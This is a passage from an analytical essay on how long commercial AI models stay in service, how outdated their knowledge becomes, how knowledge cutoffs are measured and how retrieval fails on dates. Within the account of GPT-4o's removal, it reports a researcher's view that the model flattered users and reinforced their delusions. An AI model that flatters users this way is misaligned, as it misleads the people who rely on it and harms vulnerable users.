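| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (scheduled) | 14 months |

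The shutdowns not marked "scheduled" appear to have taken place. Anthropic lists its own as complete, and endoflife.date lists OpenAI's October shutdowns as complete. OpenAI had removed those from its list of upcoming shutdowns by 18 November. Those marked "scheduled" were still to come on 26 November 2026. The date for Opus 4.5 is the least certain because only endoflife.date gives it.

Published shutdown dates can slip. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer noted that a coding model due to stop on 16 January 2026 was still working four days later. OpenAI's records now list its shutdown date as 12 February. The site endoflife.date also contains errors. It lists the same release date for o3-pro as for o3, which is almost two months too early, and shows support for Claude Haiku 4.5 ending on 15 October 2026, although Anthropic still listed the model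 as active in mid-November.

The second mistake probably comes from how Anthropic publishes its retirement plans. For each active model, it gives a date, about a year after release, before which it won't retire the model. For Haiku 4.5, that date was 15 October. These dates are only minimums, but they have been a good guide to actual retirements. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its minimum date and Opus 4 a month after its minimum, and the retirement dates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are each about two months after their minimums. If Anthropic keeps to this pattern, it will retire the models it released in November 2026 between November 2027 and January 2028.

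The average service life is hard to calculate because many models are still in service and nobody knows how long they will last. Counting their current ages as complete lives makes the average far too low. The 18 Claude models in service on 26 November were less than six months old on average because Anthropic had released many of them recently.

Averaging only retired models also underestimates how long models last, because a recent model is counted only if it was retired quickly. OpenAI has already retired three of the language models it has released since December 2025, all chat or coding variants, after five, seven and eight months. The average would include these three but leave out the ordinary GPT-5.2, which was released on the same day as its chat variant and is still active after almost a year.

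A fairer method is to choose a release period whose models have all been retired. Anthropic released ten snapshots between March 2024 and August 2025 and has retired all of them, after an average of 16 months. The six from 2024 lasted 18 months on average, and the four from 2025 lasted 12. Only two of the ten lasted at least 18 months, and only Haiku 3, a small and fast model, reached two years. This is a small sample from one company, but the service lives of OpenAI's main models have also shortened since GPT-4.

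### The short notice for GPT-4o

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give six months for generally available models. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

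OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice in its schedule. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns, but OpenAI's notice doesn't include any. OpenAI may have classed these models as specialised variants, but its examples of variants are chat, coding and deep-research versions, and GPT-4o is none of those. OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 the full six months in a notice only two weeks earlier. The date could also be a mistake, since developers have found other discrepancies between OpenAI's emails and its schedule. Whatever the reason, customers who relied on the six-month minimum have half the time they expected, so it is safer to treat the minimum as OpenAI's usual practice than as a guarantee.

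### How quickly new models arrive

Anthropic released a new Opus model about every two months between November 2025 and September 2026, each superseding the last. Opus 4.5 came out in November, Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Across all its lines, Anthropic released twelve models between 28 May and 9 November 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in 15 months.

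An Opus model therefore spends most of its service life as an old model. How many versions a company has to serve at once depends on how long each one lasts and how often a new one arrives:

$$\text{models in service} \approx \frac{\text{service life}}{\text{time between releases}}$$

Anthropic releases a new Opus every two months and keeps each one in service for 12 to 14 months, so it should have six or seven in service at a time. On 26 November it had six. If it released one every month and kept each for 14 months, it would have 14.

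According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to the number of models. Faster releases therefore give the company a reason to shorten service lives, and it says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI says it retires older models to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. When it removed o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it also said the removal would help it serve its newer models better.

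### What slows replacement

Developers often resist a new model even if it is better on average, because they have adjusted their instructions to the quirks of one snapshot and the new model can do worse on their particular tasks. In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI gave this as a reason for keeping o3-mini after releasing o4-mini, in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Sanders said that OpenAI generally didn't want to make developers "swap models every few months".

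OpenAI kept o3-mini for another year and a half, then shut it down on the same day as o4-mini, so developers who had moved to the newer model got no extra service life. When OpenAI withdrew a chat version of GPT-4o from the API in February 2026, it recommended a chat version of GPT-5.1, which it shut down in July. Developers who followed this recommendation had to move twice in just over five months.

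The developers in *Deprecation notice* were especially upset about losing models they had spent a long time fine-tuning. One threatened to switch to the French company Mistral, or to Chinese or open-source models, rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again. The complaints didn't stop the shutdowns, but complaints like these give a provider some reason to retire models slowly.

Some models last longer because replacing them means redoing old work. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, one of the oldest models on its API, dates from 2022 and has no shutdown date. It turns text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. Lists from different models aren't comparable, so a company that switches has to process its whole archive again. The model is closer to a database component than to the chatbots people mean when they call AI models outdated.

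Customers can usually buy a new cheap model, which weakens price as a reason to keep an old one. According to VentureBeat (2025), GPT-4o cost twice as much as GPT-5.1 for input text and the same for output. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o.

Cloud companies also sell these models, but retire them on their own schedules. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* set the shutdown of Claude Haiku 3 for 23 August 2026, four months after Anthropic's, and Sonnet 3.7 for 11 May, almost three months after Anthropic's. Only existing customers could keep using them. But Google Cloud's date for Opus 3 was 1 August 2025, five months before Anthropic retired it.

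Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, keeps generally available model versions for at least 12 months and may let existing customers use them for another six, according to *Model retirements*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum whether OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT would affect software on Azure. According to the accepted answer, Azure's retirement dates were separate and also depended on the type of service a customer had bought. Two GPT-4o snapshots would stop on 31 March 2026 for customers with standard deployments and on 1 October for the others. Azure also has a setting that upgrades the model when its version expires, so software can keep running on a new model without code changes.

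OpenAI may also let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, arranged through its sales team. This makes it harder to know when a model has gone out of use. A large company that relies on a model for a critical system might pay to keep it running for years.

Other resellers drop models early. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would stop offering Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September 2026. Opus 4.6 was less than seven months old, and Anthropic won't retire it before February 2027. Copilot kept Sonnet 4.6 only for individual subscribers on annual plans. GPT-4.1 left Copilot on 1 June, seven months before its scheduled API shutdown (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026). T-Systems, a German IT company, has the quickest turnover. It plans to remove Claude Opus 5 from its service on 30 November 2026, four months after Anthropic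 released it (T-Systems, *Scheduled for Retirement*).

### Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT

GPT-4o is the best-known case of users trying to save a model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and according to VentureBeat it became the default for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. When GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer accounts. Willison (2025) noted that there was no deprecation period. People who opened an old GPT-4o conversation got replies from GPT-5 instead.

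Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had built their work around the model, and others had become emotionally attached to it. The New York Times had reported on people who treated it as a romantic partner. People also grew attached to other companies' models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that people in San Francisco had held for Claude 3 Sonnet less than two weeks earlier. The funeral ended with an attempt to resurrect the model.

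Sam Altman soon relented and announced on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users could choose it. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever deprecated it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It added that it had since improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

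The 0.1% figure makes the campaign look smaller than it was. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, but the figure seems to count them in the total. If one user in twenty were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Also, 0.1% of several hundred million people is several hundred thousand people a day.

Cost and low demand may not have been the only reasons for removing GPT-4o. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. He argued that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions, and that their loyalty to it was a symptom of this. He later apologised for the wording but not for the argument. OpenAI didn't give these concerns as a reason in January, so it is unclear how much they affected the decision.

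Some business customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI kept the dated snapshots available through the API for longer. It shut down the first of them in October 2026, and if it keeps to its schedule, it will shut down the last two eleven months after GPT-4o's general availability in ChatGPT ended. The protest had won paying users about six more months, while businesses whose software called a fixed snapshot got much longer without campaigning.

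### Models that outlive their retirement

A retired model can still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Until it does, customers can't use an archived model, so preservation alone doesn't satisfy the fairer test.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, as an exception, kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and to developers who apply for access. The company chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it and found it interesting to study. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status, so it asks them about their preferences in "retirement interviews". Opus 3's answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections outside ordinary conversations, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish weekly essays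 for at least three months, which staff would review but not edit.

The 22 months in the table therefore cover only Opus 3's standard API service, and people have been able to talk to it for longer than that. Anthropic has not promised to keep other models available after their standard service ends. It is unlikely to do so for all of them, because each model costs money to serve and the number of models would keep growing.

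Open-weight models are a more durable exception, because people who have downloaded them can keep running them even if the developer stops offering them. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It can shut down GPT-5 but not the downloaded copies of the other two, so the same-model reading could be literally true of those two whenever AGI arrives. When OpenAI was about to shut down its video model Sora 2 in September 2026, less than a year after releasing it, some developers used its forum to ask it to publish the weights first.

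The available figures suggest that wide use of a model ends long before the model disappears. OpenAI said that by late January 2026 the "vast majority" of ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, which was seven weeks old. This is partly because most people use whichever model ChatGPT gives them by default. OpenAI is vaguer about API usage. It said that one group of models it was retiring had "declining usage", and VentureBeat reported that the chat version of GPT-4o had relatively low API usage three months before its shutdown. Neither description shows how many businesses still depended on the old models.

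Open weights don't guarantee continued use. T-Systems plans to stop offering GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on the same day it drops Claude Opus 5. Its customers could download GLM 5.2 and run it themselves, but they would need their own chips and staff. Most will probably switch to the suggested replacement, GLM 5.3, because that only requires changing the model's name and testing the results.

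## How out of date a model's knowledge is while it is in use

Companies retire old models, but the replacements are already out of date at release. GPT-5.1's training data ended thirteen months before OpenAI released the model. How true the stale-knowledge reading is therefore depends on how old each new model's training data is at release and how soon a model with newer data follows.

### Knowledge age

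A model's knowledge age is the time between its knowledge cutoff and the day somebody uses it:

$$\text{knowledge age} = \text{day of use} - \text{knowledge cutoff}$$

On release day this equals the cutoff lag, $L$. It then grows by a month every month, because the weights stay fixed. A person who always switches to the newest model gets fresher knowledge only when a release brings newer data. If such releases come every $P$ months and all have the same lag, the knowledge age is $L$ just after a switch and almost $L + P$ just before the next one:

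$$L \leq \text{knowledge age} < L + P$$

With a lag of three months and newer data every three months, this person's model is always between 3 and 6 months out of date, and 4.5 months on average. If newer data came twice as often, the maximum would fall from 6 months to 4.5, but the minimum would still be 3.

The lag itself is harder to shorten because it has to cover both training and testing. The strict version of the stale-knowledge reading would be false only if developers cut both $L$ and $P$ to days, or kept updating the weights after release.

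If a customer stays on one snapshot, its knowledge gets older until the model is shut down. Its age at that point is the time between its training cutoff and release plus the time it was in service. GPT-5.1's knowledge will be 30 months old at its scheduled shutdown in April 2027, and 13 of those months passed before its release. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 3 on data up to August 2023 and still offers it to paying users of the Claude app, so its knowledge was about 39 months old by late November 2026.

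### Cutoff lags in 2025 and 2026

Most of the cutoffs below come from the developers' own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so the lags for its models are counted from the end of that month and could be up to a month longer.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Released | Cutoff lag |
|---|---|---|---|
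| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | 12 November 2025 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5–6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | April 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | May 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 1–2 months |
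| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Early September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |

Fable 5.2's release date comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its cutoff comes from a software directory entry, TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and is less certain than the other models' cutoffs.

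OpenAI's lag fell from thirteen months to four in less than a year. Anthropic's shows no clear trend. It was already down to three months in November 2025 and has since risen and fallen depending on whether a release brought newer data. Of the eight Claude models below Opus 4.5 in the table, only Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 had a later cutoff than every Claude model above them. The other five reused an earlier model's cutoff. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model in November, but if TrustList is right, it had the same cutoff month as a model released ten weeks earlier.

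For this reason, $P$ is longer than the time between releases. Anthropic released a new Opus about every two months, but nearly five months passed between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, the next model with newer data. The next table is for a customer who always used whichever of these Claude models had the latest cutoff.

| Model | Used from | Knowledge age at the start | Knowledge age at the end |
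|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 months | 7–8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 2–3 months | 5–6 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1–2 months | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2 months | 5 months (on 26 November, still in use) |

This customer's model was always between one and about eight months out of date. That fits the idea that models are always somewhat stale, but not the stronger suggestion that they are stuck in the past. The improvement over the year was small. On 26 November 2026 the customer's model was further behind than Opus 4.5 had been a year earlier, because no model with newer data had come out since September.

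But few people choose a model by its cutoff, and customers who buy on price can end up much further behind. At the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic's cheapest current model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which it listed with a cutoff of February 2025. A company that used it to sort customer emails had a model with 18-month-old knowledge, while a company that paid ten times as much for Fable 5.1 had one with two-month-old knowledge. That difference disappeared when Anthropic replaced Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5, which its *Models overview* listed with a cutoff of June 2026, the same as Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Until then, buyers of the newest cheap Claude model had gone about a year without getting newer knowledge. Similarly, the ChatGPT model that denied the capture of Maduro had a 15-month-old cutoff when Anthropic was selling a model with a four-month-old cutoff.

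### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

A model's knowledge tapers off rather than ending on a single day, so Anthropic publishes both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". The two dates fall in the same month for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's comparison of models gives February 2025, but Anthropic has also given July 2025. These are presumably the two kinds of cutoff. Measured from July, the model that received the emails in the example was 13 months behind instead of 18.

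The blur is partly because people keep writing about an event for years. A model trained in June on everything then online would have seen thousands of pages about an election two years earlier, but perhaps only a few days of news about an event at the end of May.

Old copies of documents in the training data can also make a model's knowledge older than its stated cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) introduced the idea of an "effective cutoff", the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular source or topic really ends. It estimates this date by testing how well the model predicts different versions of a text. If a model predicts the 2020 version of an article better than the 2023 version, its knowledge of that article effectively ends in 2020. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) attributes the mismatches between stated and effective cutoffs in *Dated Data* to developers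 failing to remove near-duplicates, which can let many old copies of a page outweigh the current one, and to the large amount of outdated material in recent collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Cheng's method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, so outsiders can use it only on models they can run. Pęzik and colleagues built a test that works on any chatbot. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to draft about 8,400 questions from them. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, about seven for each week. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They dropped questions that could be answered without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

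Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 by comparing it with a reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.81 and 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The remaining problem is to find the date at which the scores drop. Pęzik and colleagues put them in order of event date and used a changepoint algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into segments with different averages. In its standard form for this job, the algorithm looks for the division that makes the following total as small as possible:

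$$\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} \sum_{i \in \text{segment } j} (y_i - \bar{y}_j)^2 + \lambda k$$

Here $y_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{y}_j$ is the average score in segment $j$, $k$ is the number of changepoints, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. Suppose a model scores 2 on five questions and 0 on the next five. Without a changepoint, the average is 1 and the squared errors add up to 10. With a changepoint in the middle, the errors are zero and only the penalty remains, so the algorithm puts one there if $\lambda$ is below 10. The penalty keeps the algorithm from adding a boundary at every lucky or unlucky answer. The method also allows a model to have more than one boundary.

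| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Detected drops | Average score before, between and after the drops | "Don't know" or evasive answers after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 1.67 before the first drop | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 | 46% |
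| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32% |

For Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the last drop in scores is within about a month of the developer's stated cutoff, so those cutoffs are roughly accurate. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose scores fell in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Judged by that drop, its knowledge was about 22 months old when OpenAI released it in August 2025, rather than the roughly 12 months its stated cutoff implies. It also kept answering most questions about later events, usually wrongly. This is worse for users than Claude Sonnet 4's "I don't know", which at least prompts them to look elsewhere.

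Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's earlier drop, in February 2023, may mark the end of its initial pre-training, with Anthropic adding only selected data afterwards. That would mean the model's knowledge began to thin out nearly two years before its stated cutoff. But their results also show a drop for Kimi K2, two Mistral models and Gemma 3 27B in the week of 26 February 2023, one week after Claude Sonnet 4's. Four companies are unlikely to have finished pre-training within a week of each other. A shared cause is more likely, such as a change in the web data they all collect or slightly harder questions from that point on. The late drops, which differ from model to model, are better evidence about individual cutoffs.

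A model that averages 0.72 out of 2 on events within its training period gets many of them wrong for reasons unrelated to how out of date it is. Smaller models do even worse. The version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, or weights, averaged only 0.36 before its cutoff. When a weak model makes a mistake about recent news, it may never have learned the fact in training, though people tend to blame its cutoff.

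The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's older snapshots, has a measured knowledge cutoff at the end of October 2023. OpenAI plans to keep it running until 14 January 2027, when its knowledge will be more than three years out of date. Pęzik and colleagues' questions stop in 2025, so they can't be used to check the much shorter lags that developers now report for their 2026 models.

### Outdated answers don't look uncertain

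Even a cutoff three years in the past would be manageable if a model showed obvious doubt when its answers were outdated, because users or software could check those answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is any sign that an answer is outdated. They collected 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. For each fact, they took the full list of past holders, with exact dates, from the public database Wikidata. They then put 3,511 questions about the years 2010 to 2026 to six fairly small open-weight models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

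A fact has "drifted" for a model if the right answer today differs from the one at the model's cutoff. The researchers sorted each reply into one of five states by matching it with the list of holders. The examples are from Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022.

| State | Has the fact drifted? | Reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Correct | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
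| Anachronism | No | A past holder, for the wrong period | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct answer: Sharp) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder when training ended | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct answer: Shapiro) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A past holder | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct answer: Luis Enrique) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Somebody who never held the post | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct answer: Jelavić) |

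Llama 2's answer about Paris Saint-Germain was already wrong at the model's cutoff. The club had dismissed Thomas Tuchel in December 2020, almost two years earlier. This is a small example of an effective cutoff that comes well before the official one.

Obsolete answers and confabulated names need different remedies. A current source will correct an answer that was once true, but newer training data wouldn't necessarily have prevented the model from making up a name. Somebody who sees only the reply can't tell which kind of error it contains.

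Elbadry and colleagues tested several existing methods for detecting false answers, most of which rely on signs of uncertainty. Entropy, for example, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen drifted fact than to a randomly chosen stable one. Random guessing would get 0.5, and the existing methods got 0.49 to 0.57. So these models were about as confident in facts that had expired as in facts that were still true.

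The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish drifted facts from stable ones using the numbers that pass through the network while it produces an answer. The probe scored 0.83 to 0.95 on facts it hadn't seen. Drifted facts tend to involve recent years, so a probe could score well by detecting the year in the question. To check for this, the researchers restricted the test to years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, only one of which had a cutoff before the fact changed. The probe's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the pair.

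The probe probably detects a difference in the network's internal state when it has no stored answer for the period in question and falls back on an older one. It can't detect the change itself, because a frozen network contains no trace of events after its training ended. The signal would still be useful, since Elbadry and colleagues report that a system which searches only when the probe detects drift gets comparable accuracy with fewer searches. But the probe needs access to a model's internals, so the customers of a commercial chatbot couldn't add it themselves. The test was also narrow, covering only four kinds of fact about who holds a post.

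### How retrieval works and where it fails

A system that answers with the help of search goes through several steps:

1. The system decides whether the question needs a search. Sometimes a fixed rule makes this decision, and sometimes the model does.
2. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
3. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match. Many systems compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the query and of each passage.
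4. Software adds the best passages to the model's input.
5. The model writes an answer, using both the passages and what its weights already hold.

An error at any step can produce an outdated answer. If the system doesn't search, the later steps never happen. Some systems search only when the model's output shows uncertainty, and Elbadry and colleagues' results suggest that this will miss many expired facts. Other questions don't appear to depend on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need help. The reply relied on older, more lenient American standards, showed no sign of doubt, and omitted the limit of exactly 15 that the European Union had set in February 2024. This is partly an error about place, since a change in European standards doesn't make American ones out of date for American workers.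 A person who asks about a blood test probably doesn't think of it as a question about current events, and a rule that looks for words like "today" or "latest" wouldn't detect that the answer depends on the date.

The ranking step can fail because matching by meaning handles dates badly. "The company appointed a new chief executive" means much the same in 2019 as in 2025, so the lists of numbers for the two announcements will be similar. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests this weakness. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) The test covers ten subjects that change often, such as company leadership and sports transfers, and uses Wikipedia to record and date each change between 1 January 2024 and 31 October 2025. The models tested all had cutoffs before 2024, so none could have learned these changes in training.

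Some of their questions need only a single dated fact, while others, such as who the world's richest person is, need several. In their data, Elon Musk regained that title on 8 June 2024 and held it until Larry Ellison overtook him for a day on 10 September 2025.

| Type of question | Example | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Who was the richest person in March 2014? | A fact from before 2024 |
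| One date | Who was the richest on 20 August 2025? | One recorded change |
| Several dates | Who held the title at any point in 2024? | The full sequence of changes |
| Several sources | Which company's rising share price cost Musk the title on 10 September 2025? | Changes about different subjects, combined |
| Common sense | What is the brightest star in the night sky? | Nothing recent; checks that an update did no damage |

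Liu and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with methods that change the weights, such as further training and editing individual facts. Most of the methods performed poorly. Changing the weights tended to damage older knowledge, and retrieval often produced answers that mixed up the order of events.

This result is less favorable to search than Suzgun and Zou's test of commercial chatbots on the day's news, but the two tests measure different things. The answer to a multiple-choice question about this morning's news is usually in one article, and the newest article is the right one. To answer who held a title on a certain day last year, a model has to find the right point in a sequence of titleholders, and a search may return five articles that each name a different person. Liu and colleagues also used models that were at least 22 months out of date by the end of the test period, so newer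 models may do better.

Their own remedy, Chronos, adds dates to the ranking. Each stored fact gets a score that combines its similarity to the query with its closeness in time:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{similarity} + (1 - \alpha) \times e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the time between the date of the fact and the period the question is about, $\tau$ sets how quickly a fact loses relevance as $\Delta$ grows, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to similarity. Chronos then arranges the best-scoring facts on a timeline and links those about the same person or organisation, so that the model receives a history instead of unconnected passages.

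The formula can give the right fact a low score. The correct answer for 20 August 2025 is Musk, because of a change on 8 June 2024, 438 days earlier. Ellison's one day at the top came 21 days after the date in question. If $\tau$ is 100 days, the time part of the score is about 0.01 for the fact that answers the question and 0.81 for Ellison. When something changes rarely, its last change is often far in the past, so ranking by closeness in time penalises the fact that is needed. A system that took only the top result would get this question wrong, but Chronos retrieves several facts at once, so the older one may still make the list, and the timeline then helps the model use it.

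In the last step, the model combines new evidence with older knowledge from its training. Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3, in which the replies called real articles from 2025 fake, is an extreme example. In a more ordinary case, a summary of a company's strategy might take this year's sales from a search result and the chief executive's name from the weights. Both would sound equally confident, and a reader who checked the sales figure would probably trust the rest. Chronos has a similar weakness because it fills gaps in the timeline with earlier events from the outdated model's memory. The anachronisms in Elbadry and colleagues' data show that models also get facts wrong about periods their training covered.

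### What search repairs and what it doesn't

Search works best on a single fact that somebody has asked about, such as an election result, a share price or the name of a minister. Developers can also spare the model a search by putting a few important facts in its system prompt, the standing instructions that software adds to every conversation. Willison reproduces part of Anthropic's system prompt for Claude. It includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. According to the notice, these events came after the training data ended, so Claude has no other information about them. This fix is easy and reliable, but it can cover only a small part of what happens in a year, because every added line takes up space in every conversation.

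Habits are much harder to correct, because nobody asks a question that would trigger a search. For example, Anthropic lists three changes in Fable 5.1 that break software written for Fable 5. One is that a setting forcing the model to use a tool now returns an error. Fable 5.1's training data ended in June 2026, and these changes became public in September. So unless Anthropic taught it the new rules separately, a programmer who asks Fable 5.1 to write software that calls Fable 5.1 may get code that fails. Pasting in the current documentation will probably fix the next attempt, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the error can return in the next conversation or later in the same file. The same applies to anything a model does by default, such as choosing a software library or assuming a tax allowance in a household budget. Outdated defaults are also harder to notice than outdated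 answers, since old code often still works but is slower or less secure than current code.

A model's sense of the present is similarly hard to fix. Software can write today's date into the input, but the date doesn't show how much has happened since the training data ended, and models are unreliable even about when that was. Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023, a year too early. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the boundary that Pęzik and colleagues measured. The original ChatGPT had a September 2021 cutoff, which people quoted all over the web, so gpt-oss-120b may have picked up the date from there.

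Suppose a user tells Claude Fable 5 that it is late November 2026 and asks, with search turned off, which Opus model to build a product on. Its training data ended in January, before Opus 4.6 came out. The newest Opus in that data is Opus 4.5, which Anthropic is due to retire within two months. To avoid recommending it, the model would have to infer that its list is out of date from the current date and the fact that AI companies release new models every few months. Whether a language model makes this inference depends on its training, which developers could improve without adding newer facts.

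## Whether models can learn after release and whether AGI requires it

A model trained to allow for the possibility that its facts are out of date may give more careful answers, but it still won't learn from its users. Under the no-learning reading, this will remain true of deployed models until AGI arrives. Whether that is already false depends on which of four different things people mean by "learning".

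### Four things called learning

Suppose an accountant uses an AI assistant to keep her firm's books. On Monday, the assistant spreads the cost of an $800 printer over three years. She explains that her firm writes off any purchase under $1,000 immediately, and the assistant corrects the entry. On Friday, she starts a new conversation and asks the assistant to record an $850 desk.

| What people call learning | What changes after Monday | Friday's entry |
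|---|---|---|
| Use of text in the current conversation | Nothing | Wrong again, unless she goes back to Monday's conversation |
| Saved notes or memory files | The software saves a note about the rule and adds it to later conversations | Right, if the software loads the note and the model applies it |
| Periodic retraining by the developer | The developer may use the conversation to train a later model | Wrong again, because the later model is months away |
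| Changes to the weights from use | A short training run alters the model's weights during the week | Right, without any note |

Models learn quickly within a conversation, and one explanation of the $1,000 rule is usually enough. But as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, the improvement disappears once the correction is no longer in the model's input.

Saved notes are already common. ChatGPT and Claude both store short "memories", and programmers write instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session. But many businesses still lose the corrections their employees make to an AI's work. Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement* gives the example of a retailer's AI agent that applies the wrong refund policy to a damaged item. An employee fixes the case, but weeks later the agent makes the same mistake with another customer.

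Retraining by the developer is slow and suits only lessons that hold for everyone. A developer wouldn't want to train the accountant's limit into a model that all its customers use, because another firm might set its limit at $2,500.

A whole system can already learn simple facts through saved notes, such as by keeping the $1,000 rule for months, so the no-learning reading is tenable only as a claim about models. The distinction matters because notes work less well for skills. An experienced accountant can often tell that an invoice looks wrong, but she would struggle to write down how she knows. The argument about AGI is mostly about skills of this kind.

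### Why it is hard to update the weights

The oldest problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in a newsletter about AI. It follows from how training works. Each update moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error on the new examples, $L_{\text{new}}$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the effect on the error on older material is approximately

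$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

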